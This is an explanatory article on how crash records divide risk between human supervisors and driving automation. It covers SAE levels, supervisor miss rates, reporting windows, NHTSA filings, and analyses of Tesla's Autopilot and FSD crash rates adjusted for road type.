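# Separating human and machine contributions to risk in jointly operated systems

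## What a joint accident record can and cannot show

In a jointly operated system, a person and a machine share control of one task. The most studied example is a car that steers, brakes and accelerates while its driver watches the road. Other examples are software that reads medical scans alongside a radiologist and an AI agent whose work a programmer reviews. Accidents, claims and errors from such a task are usually logged in a joint record, a single record for the pair. Insurers, regulators, courts and researchers try to work out how much of the risk comes from the person, the machine and the way the two interact. The record alone is rarely enough, mostly because the same total can be divided among these three sources in many ways.

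A car owner drives some miles by hand and others with the car's automation switched on. Her insurer's claims history might list a scraped door and a rear-end collision, with dates and repair bills, but not who or what was steering. *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe*, a marketing post from the American insurer Lemonade, says that most car insurance treats every mile the same, whoever is driving. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Lemonade sells a policy that cuts the per-mile rate by about half for miles that Tesla's software drives. To offer this policy, the company needed data from the car itself.

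### Risk, exposure and mode

Insurers measure risk by multiplying frequency, how often claims occur, by severity, the average cost of a claim. Frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure, the actuarial term for the amount of activity over which harm could occur. In an example from Werner and Modlin's textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), an insurer with 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 exposures has a frequency of 5%. If those claims cost $300 million in all, severity is $3,000 and the expected loss per exposure is 5% of $3,000, or $150. In home insurance, the unit of exposure is one house for one year. On the road, the useful unit is the mile, so a rate might be given as crashes per million miles. Crash counts can stand in for cost only if the crashes on both sides of a comparison are about equally severe. A system that prevented many parking scrapes but caused a few motorway collisions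 could lower the crash frequency while raising the total cost.

Exposure data is harder to get than exposure is to define. *Usage-Based Insurance and Telematics* (Cappelletti, 2025) notes that car insurers have normally relied on policyholders' own estimates of how far they will drive in the coming year. Telematics replaces the estimate with a measurement, using a phone app, a plug-in device or the car's own hardware to send the insurer data on how far the vehicle travels and how it is driven. Cappelletti's list of what these devices collect, unchanged since 2016, covers time of day, type of road, hard braking and aggressive cornering, but not whether a human or a program was braking.

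That missing item is the mode, which is whether the person is operating alone or the machine is operating under the person's supervision at a given moment. A system is engaged when it is on and controlling the task. The person's duties while it is engaged depend on the kind of system. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, provides the usual vocabulary for describing them.

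| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
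| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

Partial automation means Level 2. The person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to wording reprinted in SAE Update (2022), the standards body's magazine. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, although the words "Full Self-Driving" suggest more automation.

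In a Level 4 driverless system, no person is responsible for watching the road; according to SAE's chart (2021), its features "will not require you to take over driving". Waymo's robotaxis work this way, and their crash record comes much closer to describing a machine on its own. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Even for driverless fleets, only a few operators supply the mileage needed for such a calculation. Partial automation adds a further obstacle because a supervisor, the person who watches the machine and can correct or override it, is present in every mile.

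### Two equations

The car owner's overall crash rate is a weighted average of her rates in the two modes:

total rate = u × R_on + (1 − u) × R_off

Here u is the share of her miles driven with the machine engaged, R_on is the crash rate over those miles, and R_off is the rate over the miles she drives by hand. Suppose her total rate is 4 crashes per million miles and she uses the automation for half of them. The total rate then shows only that R_on and R_off average 4. R_on could be 2 and R_off 6, or the reverse. The total rate can also change when neither R_on nor R_off does. If R_on is 2 and R_off is 6, and she starts using the system for three-quarters of her miles, the total rate falls from 4 to 3 although neither the software nor her driving has improved.

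Recording the mode for both miles and crashes removes this ambiguity. Tesla's *Safety Score*, a telematics rating for its customers, forecasts R_off by predicting collisions per million miles driven without the supervised system engaged. For R_on, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's own count of 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion engaged miles in the United States and Canada, or about 0.19 per million miles.

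A gap between R_on and R_off does not by itself show that the automation made anything safer. SAE Update describes Level 2 systems as typically operating in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, and such miles may be safer for everybody. Confounding is a difference in risk that comes from where, when or by whom a system is used, and not from the system.

Even without confounding, R_on describes two parties at once. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), which reviews the newer driving software, observes that the safety of Tesla's system depends both on the software's ability to drive and on the supervisor's ability to monitor and intervene. Splitting the two takes an equation for the pair rate, R, which is R_on under a shorter name:

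R = e × m + h

The machine error rate, e, is the number of dangerous machine errors per unit of exposure, including those the supervisor corrects. An error is dangerous if it would cause harm if the supervisor did nothing. The miss rate, m, is the share of those errors that the supervisor fails to correct in time. Human-added harm, h, is the harm per unit of exposure that the supervisor causes while the machine is engaged, for instance by turning the wheel sharply when the car was about to steer correctly.

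The product in the middle of the equation comes from the testing of prototypes. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a test car and its safety driver as one system, whose observed failures include the rate of autonomy failures times the rate at which the supervisor fails to mitigate them. On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2019), Phil Koopman distinguishes a supervisor who does not react in time from one who reacts incorrectly. In the notation above, a late or incorrect response to a real machine error counts towards m, and a harmful response to no error at all counts towards h. An analyst first has to remove crashes in which neither party played a part, such as a parked car struck from behind, because the equation does not cover them.

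### Two machines with one record

Set h to zero, so that supervisors sometimes miss errors but never add any harm of their own, and compare two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous machine errors per million miles (e) | 100 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor misses (m) | 1% | 10% |
| Crashes per million miles with the supervisor (e × m) | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles without the supervisor | 100 | 10 |

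An insurer is right to charge both owners the same premium if their crashes are equally severe. But a company that wants to remove the supervisor faces a tenfold difference that no amount of crash data from supervised driving will reveal. More supervised miles would make the estimate of 1 more precise but would not help separate e from m.

If h is zero, the record sets a lower bound on e. Since m cannot exceed 100%, e must be at least as large as R, so either machine on its own would crash at least once per million miles. The record sets no upper bound on e. If h may be above zero, the lower bound no longer holds. For example, a System C whose machine never errs and whose supervisor causes one crash per million miles by grabbing the wheel needlessly would have the same record as the other two, but it would be safer without the supervisor.

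Tesla's published figure is consistent with an equally wide range of software error rates. Suppose, in the equation's favor, that all 830 major collisions resulted from machine errors that a driver missed. If drivers miss one dangerous error in ten, the software makes one about every 530,000 miles. If they miss one in a thousand, it makes one about every 5,300 miles. Lemonade's headline about miles that a Tesla "drives itself" therefore credits the car alone with a result that car and driver produced together.

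Koopman argues that the less often a machine fails, the less reliable its supervisor becomes, because a person who has had nothing to do for a long time loses focus. This gives some reason to expect matches like the one between A and B, which could be the same car a few years apart. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver misses ten times as large a share of them, so the crash rate is unchanged. Koopman's curves are hypothetical, and the two changes need not cancel exactly. Still, a flat crash rate is weak evidence that the software has not improved.

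### Data that would tell them apart

The simplest addition to an accident record is a log of interventions, the moments when the supervisor takes over from the machine or corrects it. For every crash, System A's supervisor makes 99 successful corrections and System B's makes 9, so a log of a modest amount of driving would distinguish the two systems. But drivers also take over because the car is driving too slowly or has picked the wrong lane. Someone therefore has to judge whether a crash would have followed without each intervention, a counterfactual that the log does not contain.

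Researchers can also stage the errors themselves and measure m directly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which the automation, without warning, followed a path that would end in a side collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened in time. The share of drivers who fail to intervene is a miss rate for that type of error. This rate is probably lower than it would be on the road, because the experimenters had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and they staged a failure in every automated trial. A commuter who has used the same software for years without incident has much less reason to keep watching. The experiment was designed to study how drivers exercise control, and its miss rate would need adjustment before it could be applied to the road.

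Running the machine without a supervisor, in simulation or on a closed track, would measure e to the extent that the test conditions resemble the road. If h is zero, measuring either e or the miss rate is enough, because the other can be calculated from R. For example, one crash per million miles and a miss rate of 10% imply ten dangerous errors per million miles. If supervisors also cause harm, an analyst needs one more measurement.

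### Prediction, causal effect and attribution

Whether someone needs e and m depends on which of three questions they are asking, and people often answer one question with evidence that bears on another.

An insurer setting next year's premium needs to predict what this pair will cost. For that, u, R_on, R_off and the average cost of a claim are enough, so long as similar people keep supervising the same software on similar roads. A software update can easily break that condition. Insurance Journal also reported that Lemonade anticipates further rate cuts as Tesla releases software updates. An update changes e, but whether R falls as a result depends on what the drivers then do. A forecast that spans an update therefore also has to estimate the update's effect on R.

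That question is about the causal effect of adding or removing either party. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) explain in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* why good prediction does not answer it. A previous hospital stay may help predict which heart patients will die, but that does not mean that admitting fewer patients would save lives. Similarly, engaged automation could predict a low claim rate without causing it.

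The data needed to answer a causal question depend on the change in question. To estimate the effect of removing the machine, one compares R with the rate the same person would have had driving by hand on the same roads, which requires an unconfounded R_off but neither e nor m. Removing the supervisor changes the rate from R to e, so estimating that effect requires e. Estimating the effect of improving one party while keeping both requires e and m separately, because the value of a better supervisor depends on how many machine errors there are to catch. Lowering the miss rate by half a percentage point would prevent 0.5 crashes per million miles in System A and 0.05 in System B.

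Attribution concerns who is responsible for one accident that has already happened. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes, and then that it did so in their individual cases. The court found the general claim unproven for the three lower doses and open to consideration only for the highest. In the two cases selected for closer attention, it found that the individual claim could not be established. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is odd because it is already known that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, and the uncertainty is about whether one led to the other.

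A crash under partial automation poses the same difficulty. The data may prove that the software let the car drift out of its lane and that the driver was looking at her phone, but not how much each contributed. With h at zero, every crash in System A and System B required both a machine error and a human miss, so we cannot divide the blame using e and m. The rates only give context for judging a particular miss. A driver who missed an error seems to have more to explain if supervisors catch 99 errors in 100 than if they miss one in ten, although hers may have been the hardest of the hundred to catch.

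## How records decide who was in control

An analyst can calculate R_on and R_off only after assigning every crash to a mode, automation on or automation off. The mode is sometimes unclear, because drivers often take over in the last seconds before an impact and some override the software without switching it off. Anyone who keeps crash statistics needs a rule for these cases, and the choice of rule can change which rate a crash counts toward.

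### From sensor to statistic

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, Fortune (2026) reported. The National Transportation Safety Board drew on data from the car for its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). It reported that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, also described the override but said that the system wasn't engaged at the time of the crash, according to Transport Topics (2026). So the investigators and the company agree that the driver overrode the system, but not on whether a system counts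 as engaged while its driver is overriding it.

A crash goes through several steps before it becomes a statistic. First, it needs a trigger, an event serious enough for the crash to be counted. Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, also accepts other outcomes, such as a death. The car's data then supply a mode flag, which shows whether the car's automation was on. A look-back window sets the period before impact in which the flag counts. The flag and the window determine the crash's category, such as "Level 2 engaged", and the company publishes or files a report.

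The death in Katy meets NHTSA's trigger, but the mode flag is open to dispute, and the crash's classification could also depend on the time window. The NTSB's preliminary report does not give the time between the override and the impact. If the car started near the speed limit and accelerated at 0.5 g, it needed about four seconds to reach the 73 mph that Elluswamy reported, which is close to the limit of Tesla's five-second window. If the crash counts as automated, it enters R_on, probably as human-added harm; otherwise it enters R_off and makes unassisted driving look worse.

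### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla counts a crash as automated if the system was on at impact or turned off less than five seconds earlier. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers to report a sufficiently serious crash if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. "Engaged" here includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, so the definition covers a case where a driver presses the button, does not notice that the system has stayed off, and lets go of the wheel.

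A crash involving a Level 2 car must be reported only if it also killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If a vehicle was towed but none of these things happened, the manufacturer must report the crash promptly only if the car has a Level 3 to 5 system. For those cars, manufacturers also file a separate monthly report that covers many crashes causing only property damage.

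The tow-truck distinction dates from the latest amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025. Under the previous version, a tow-away was enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable too, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains. The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and removed duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies. Level 2 crash counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because some crashes no longer have to be reported.

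Crash counts are also hard to compare between companies because a manufacturer must report only the crashes it learns about, whether from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. A company whose cars transmit crash data will probably learn about more of them. NHTSA also found that, under earlier versions of the order, companies had reported some Level 2 systems as higher-level automation and some higher-level systems as Level 2.

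### Ten crashes under three windows

The ten invented crashes below show how much the window can matter. With a window of zero, a crash counts as automated only if the system was still on at impact. The third column shows whether a machine error contributed, which a real analyst would not know in advance.

| Time from switch-off to impact | What happened | Machine error? | 0 s | 5 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
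| Still on | Car hits a stopped truck while the driver looks at a phone | Yes | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Still on | Driver presses the accelerator by mistake | No | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| 1 s | Driver brakes too late for a truck the car ignored | Yes | Manual | Automated | Automated |
| 3 s | Car veers; driver grabs the wheel and hits a barrier | Yes | Manual | Automated | Automated |
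| 4 s | Driver takes over to park and hits a post | No | Manual | Automated | Automated |
| 7 s | System gives up in roadworks; driver never regains control | Yes | Manual | Manual | Automated |
| 12 s | Car enters a closed lane; driver cannot merge back in time | Yes | Manual | Manual | Automated |
| 15 s | Driver leaves the motorway and runs a red light | No | Manual | Manual | Automated |
| 25 s | Driver, now steering, reads a text and hits the car ahead | No | Manual | Manual | Automated |
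| 60 s | Driver reverses into a wall | No | Manual | Manual | Manual |

Suppose these are the only crashes in 10 million miles with the system on and 10 million miles by hand. A window of zero gives two automated crashes and eight manual ones, so the automation appears four times as safe as manual driving. With five seconds, each mode has five crashes. With 30 seconds, nine crashes are automated and one is manual, so the automation appears nine times as dangerous. Real data would shift less, because many manual crashes happen on trips where nobody has used the automation.

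A short window misses failed handovers. In the table, a window of zero includes only one of the five crashes with a machine error, while a five-second window includes three. A window of zero would also reward bad design, because software that switched itself off one second before every collision would have a perfect record. Tesla's five-second window would include those collisions, but a driver who has been watching passively may need more than five seconds to understand a confusing situation and get out of it.

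The 30-second window catches all five, but it also attributes to the machine four crashes that the driver alone caused. By the end of the window, the driver may have left the motorway, stopped at a junction and started a different maneuver. The window also makes the automated crash rate too high if crashes within it count as automated but the miles driven by hand do not. At 60 mph, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds. If the driver switches the system off once every ten engaged miles and manual driving is just as risky, the automated rate is 5% too high. In town, at 30 mph and with a switch-off every mile, it is 25% too high. A five-second window reduces these errors to about 1% and 4%. Counting the miles driven within the window as automated would remove them.

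Whether to count crashes within five or 30 seconds of the system switching off depends on what the count is for. Thirty seconds suits NHTSA, which uses its reports to find crashes that deserve investigation, because an unnecessary report adds some paperwork while a missing one could hide a defect. Five seconds is easier to defend for a crash rate, although a company could avoid the argument by publishing the number of crashes at each interval after switch-off. Even then, an analyst would need to know why the system switched off to distinguish a driver who was parking and crashed four seconds later from a failed handover that led to a crash after seven.

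### A log of reasons

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires cars with automated lane keeping systems to carry a data storage system that records when the automation goes on or off. These cars drive themselves on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the automation goes off, the log shows whether the driver used the off switch or overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating. If the system asks the driver to take over, the log gives the reason, such as a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also records collisions, emergency maneuvers, occasions when the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input, and the software version.

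With such a log, an analyst can apply any time window afterwards. The log would show that the roadworks handover began with a request from the system, and that the parking driver just switched the system off. It would also have a separate entry for a driver flooring the accelerator. The regulation does use short windows for some details. For instance, the car must keep the start of a lane change only if a collision, an override or certain other events follow soon after. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second either way, so an analyst cannot always tell which side of a five-second limit a close case falls on.

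These requirements do not apply to the supervised systems behind most of the evidence on partial automation. Driver assistance has a separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). According to a meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, the responsible UN working party agreed that the log's data could be used to determine liability, but that this was not the primary goal.

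A log of who was in control also leaves out much of what the supervisor was doing. Someone who crashes two seconds after taking over may have been drowsy for several minutes. In 2026, trade bodies for carmakers and parts suppliers proposed that crash recorders keep drowsiness warnings from the last ten minutes before a collision and distraction warnings from the last four, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. These warnings could help explain why a supervisor missed something, even though nobody would use a ten-minute window to decide whether the person or the machine was driving.

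### When a company redraws the categories

Even with a fixed window, a crash rate depends on how the company defines its categories. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined the effect of a change in Tesla's categories. Until early 2021, Tesla published separate crash rates for driving with Autopilot (its Level 2 system), with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and with neither. In January 2023, it revised its figures back to 2018 and sorted them into two categories, using Autopilot technology and not using it. Tesla explained that it had found duplicate crashes, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage records.

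The Autopilot category kept its meaning, but its quarterly rates changed by between −10.8% and +12.7%, with an average fall of 3.6%. The non-Autopilot rates changed more. The new non-Autopilot category averaged 72.3 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 48.7 in the old category with active safety features and 69.7 in the one without them. The averages cover different periods, but this explains little of the gap, because the new rate still averages 71.3 over the eleven quarters for which Tesla had published both old rates.

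Goodall's argument is that a merged rate should be an average of the two old ones, weighted by miles. In the first quarter of 2020, the old rates were 44.1 with active safety features and 64.1 without, and the merged rate was 61.3. The share of miles with active safety features then follows:

share = (61.3 − 64.1) / (44.1 − 64.1) = 0.14

So only 14% of non-Autopilot miles would have been driven with active safety features on. Goodall calculates that cars would have traveled about 6.3 times as far without the features as with them. The ratio would be even higher in the two other quarters that allow the calculation.

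This is hard to reconcile with how the cars work. According to the 2023 owner's manuals, emergency braking is turned on at the start of every drive and operates between about 3 and 124 mph. To turn it off, the driver has to park and use a menu, every time. Goodall also cites a study of cars of various makes brought in for service, which found that 93% of front crash prevention systems were on. Nearly all non-Autopilot miles should therefore have had at least one safety feature running, and the merged rate should have been close to 48.7.

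Goodall considers whether Tesla counted only miles driven with every feature running, but that is impossible because some features work only below 10 mph and others only above 40. Tesla may have used some other definition or left some data out of the revised rates, but the calculation cannot show which. The calculation depends on the assumption that the revision barely changed the underlying crashes and miles, yet in eight of the eleven quarters the merged rate was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for a weighted average. Still, corrections as small as those to the Autopilot rates would not raise 48.7 to 71.3, so the discrepancy still needs an explanation. Goodall, who has been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, calls for more transparency and draws no conclusion about the cars' safety.

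The choice of category strongly affects any comparison. Over the same eleven quarters, the revised Autopilot rate averages 27.0. The old rate with active safety features is 1.8 times that, and the new non-Autopilot rate is 2.6 times. These ratios may not reflect differences in safety, since Autopilot miles were mostly on freeways. "Manual" also misdescribes the comparison group. If emergency braking prevents a collision while a person is steering, the machine has lowered R_off, and the gap between R_on and R_off understates what the car's technology contributes.

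### What the public filings leave out

NHTSA's order does not require companies to report miles driven in each mode, so crash rates cannot be calculated from its data alone. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found that Tesla's monthly reports of driver-assistance crashes rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July. The order's June 2025 amendment cannot explain the rise, which began months later. Either more driving with the systems on or more crashes per mile could explain it.

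The order also lets companies ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA asks companies to keep these requests narrow and specific. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts all three on virtually every report, including 99.9% of the written accounts. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Since Tesla files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, most of the public data set has no written account of the crash.

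Lambert has tried to recover some of the missing information by matching the time, city and vehicle in Tesla's filings to local news about fatal crashes. One match is a crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, on July 12, 2026, in which a Tesla turning left failed to yield to a motorcycle and three people died. Tesla's filing records a left turn at 20 mph and marks the system "Verified Engaged", but does not show whether the software or the driver began the turn. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two other cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches.

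The redactions may hide evidence in the software's favor as well as evidence against it. The fields that Lambert lists as readable include the location, the vehicle and its speed before the crash, but not pedal position. If the Katy crash had appeared only in such a filing, without a federal investigation or a lawsuit, readers would have learned that someone died, that the system was engaged and that the car was going very fast on a residential street, but not that the driver was pressing the accelerator to the floor.

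## Crash rates with the system on and off

Once every crash is assigned to a mode, an analyst can divide the crashes in each mode by the miles driven in it to get the crash rates R_on and R_off. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported the equivalent of 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot engaged and 48.8 for manual driving with the active safety features on. The Autopilot rate was about half the manual rate at least partly because Tesla owners used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians and people crash less often per mile even without automation. Estimating Autopilot's own effect requires comparing the two rates on the same types of road.

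### Goodall's adjustment for road type

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021 to estimate how much of the gap in crash rates comes from differences in road type. Tesla did not publish crashes by road type at the time, so Goodall took two pieces of information from other sources.

The freeway shares came from an unpublished 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded 323,384 miles of driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. About 93% of the Autopilot miles were on roads with a speed limit of 55 mph or more, which Goodall counts as freeways, compared with 30% of the manual miles. The relative danger of the roads came from SHRP 2, a study that recorded about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They had 386 severe or police-reportable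 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, a rate 2.01 times as high.

With these numbers, a system that had no effect on safety would still have appeared 37% safer than manual driving, just because of where people used it.

To remove this advantage for the first quarter of 2021, let f be the crash rate with Autopilot on freeways. If the rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, then

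23.9 = 0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f

which gives 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. The SHRP 2 drivers did 28% of their miles on freeways. On that mix of roads, the Autopilot rate would have been

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same steps raise the manual rate from 48.8 to 49.4 (49.5 in Goodall's table, because of rounding). The change is small because Tesla owners driving by hand already used a fairly typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

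Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%. The adjusted results vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Autopilot's crash rate was 32% lower than the manual rate in early 2020, but it was higher in two quarters of 2019. (The abstract of Goodall's preprint describes the two groups as Level 3 and Level 2. They were Level 2 and Level 1, as the published abstract has it.)

The 28% freeway mix does not affect these percentages, because Goodall treats other roads as 2.01 times as dangerous as freeways in both modes. The percentages depend heavily on that ratio, however. Autopilot's average advantage would be 26% if the ratio were 1.5, and would disappear if it were 2.32.

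The 2.01 could be too high or too low. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deploys, and in SHRP 2 airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26 elsewhere. Adjusting with that ratio would slightly increase Autopilot's advantage, but the ratio is based on only about nine crashes. Tesla has since published its own crash counts by road type, and in 2025 its manual drivers had 3.5 times as many such crashes per mile off the highway as on it. Applied to the older data, that ratio would make Autopilot about a third more dangerous than manual driving. But it comes from different years and uses a different definition of a highway, so it isn't a reliable replacement either. Goodall's analysis is good evidence that road type explains most of the raw gap, but it doesn't establish whether Autopilot made driving safer or more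 dangerous.

### A reanalysis with a different baseline

In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024) applied Goodall's method to newer Tesla data and found a statistically significant benefit. The researchers, who work for the engineering consultancy Exponent, converted the manual crash rate to what it would have been on highways alone and left the Autopilot rate unchanged. This slightly disadvantages Autopilot, because its rate still includes some miles on more dangerous roads.

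They then fitted a regression to the two series, which put the manual highway rate at 40.39 at the start of the period and the Autopilot rate 8.38, or 21%, lower. The p-value was 0.027, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if Autopilot made no difference. The gap also widened over time, because the Autopilot rate fell while the manual rate stayed flat.

Both analyses adjust the comparison between modes only for the share of miles on freeways. Their results most likely differ because they use different baselines. Goodall's figures imply a manual freeway rate of about 28.5, well below 40.39. Lennox and colleagues took their data from Tesla's website in May 2023, after the revision that raised the average manual rate from 48.7 to 71.3 for the same quarters.

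The gap between Autopilot and manual driving depends heavily on which manual baseline is used. Adjusting for freeway driving lowers the revised manual rate from 71.3 to 41.8, and the revised Autopilot rate of 27.0 is 35% below that. The same adjustment lowers the old manual rate from 48.7 to 28.5, and the Autopilot rate is only 5% below that. Nobody outside Tesla has explained the jump between the old and revised manual rates, so the statistically significant result depends on a baseline that may not describe ordinary manual driving. The p-values also leave out the uncertainty in the borrowed freeway shares and crash ratio, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

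### What road type leaves out

Crash rates depend on the driver as well as the road. Goodall used a survey of 424 Tesla owners, of whom fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers. Reweighting the crash rates to match the ages of all licensed drivers raised them by about 11%. This matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but it doesn't change the gap between the rates with Autopilot on and off, because the survey data was applied to both in the same way. If cautious owners use Autopilot for a larger share of their miles than reckless owners do, the adjustment doesn't correct for that.

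Weather is another problem. Some features do not work in rain or snow, which leaves more of the bad-weather miles to manual driving.

A harder problem is that drivers choose when to take over. Goodall notes that they often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or get ready to leave a freeway, both of which carry extra risk. Tesla's five-second window catches only some of the resulting crashes. Suppose that 5% of freeway miles are difficult, with ten times the crash rate of the rest, and that drivers use Autopilot for half of all freeway miles but usually take over for the difficult ones. If 1% of the Autopilot miles and 9% of the manual miles are difficult, the relative crash rates are

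Autopilot: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

manual: 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.81

Autopilot appears 40% safer on the same type of road, although in this example it is exactly as safe as a human on every mile. The drivers may be right to take over where the software is weak.

The bias can also work against the machine. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes*, collected reports of 180 crashes involving automated test cars in San Francisco. About 38% of crashes in automated mode happened at night, compared with 18% in manual mode. The companies may have done more of their automated testing at night, or the software may have performed poorly in the dark. Crash reports alone cannot separate these explanations because they do not show how many miles the cars drove at night in each mode.

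### Tesla's road-by-road figures

The evidence on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is more detailed. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of data supporting its application for European approval, gives crashes and miles for four classes of road in North America from January to October 2025, so an analyst no longer needs to use a crash ratio from other drivers. The table shows major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, per 100 million miles. The manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features.

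| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate | FSD lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 11.8 | 21.3 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 14.4 | 45.9 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 38.3 | 76.0 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 59.7 | 99.9 | 40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 50.7 | 61% |

Arterials are main roads for through traffic, collectors carry traffic within a town, and local access roads lead to particular addresses. If FSD had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, there would have been about 750 major collisions over the same miles. There were 382, or 49% fewer. So road type explains some of the 61% gap, but much less than it did for Autopilot.

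Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of driving situations. It calls the results "observational associations" and says they are not causal estimates. The FSD figures come only from vehicles with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer, but the definition of the manual group does not include this restriction. Newer cars, or the people who buy them, could account for part of the gap.

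Confounding could explain the whole gap only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road. That is a large difference, although a single mechanism produces most of it in the invented freeway example above. Tesla's lane-change data give some reason to take the possibility seriously. Minor collisions during highway lane changes were 99% less common with FSD than in manual driving, even though the comparison included only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had turned the FSD option on. For highway driving as a whole, the reduction in minor collisions was 52%. FSD may be especially good at changing lanes, but drivers may also be making the awkward lane changes themselves.

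An attentive driver using FSD probably crashes less often than the same driver without it, at least on some roads, but the 49% figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect.

### Comparisons with the average car

Tesla's best-known claims are much larger. In November 2025, it advertised "7x fewer major collisions" with FSD, and the company's finance chief reportedly called an FSD car "10x safer" than one driven by a human. These claims compare FSD with the average American vehicle instead of with other Teslas.

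Tesla calculates that average from two government sources, dividing the total miles driven in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed away. Neither source separates highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so the company splits the national rate in the same proportions as the rate for its own manual drivers. It justifies this by the size and spread of its US fleet of over three million vehicles.

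The main weakness is the mismatch in severity. A car can need a tow without an airbag deploying, so the national figure includes many milder crashes that Tesla would not count. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, a Reuters investigation in May 2026 found that Tesla's figures exaggerated the benefit by a factor of three. Dividing seven by three gives 2.3, which is close to the raw gap of 2.5 between FSD and manual driving within Tesla's own fleet. Matching the road types reduces that gap to about 2.0.

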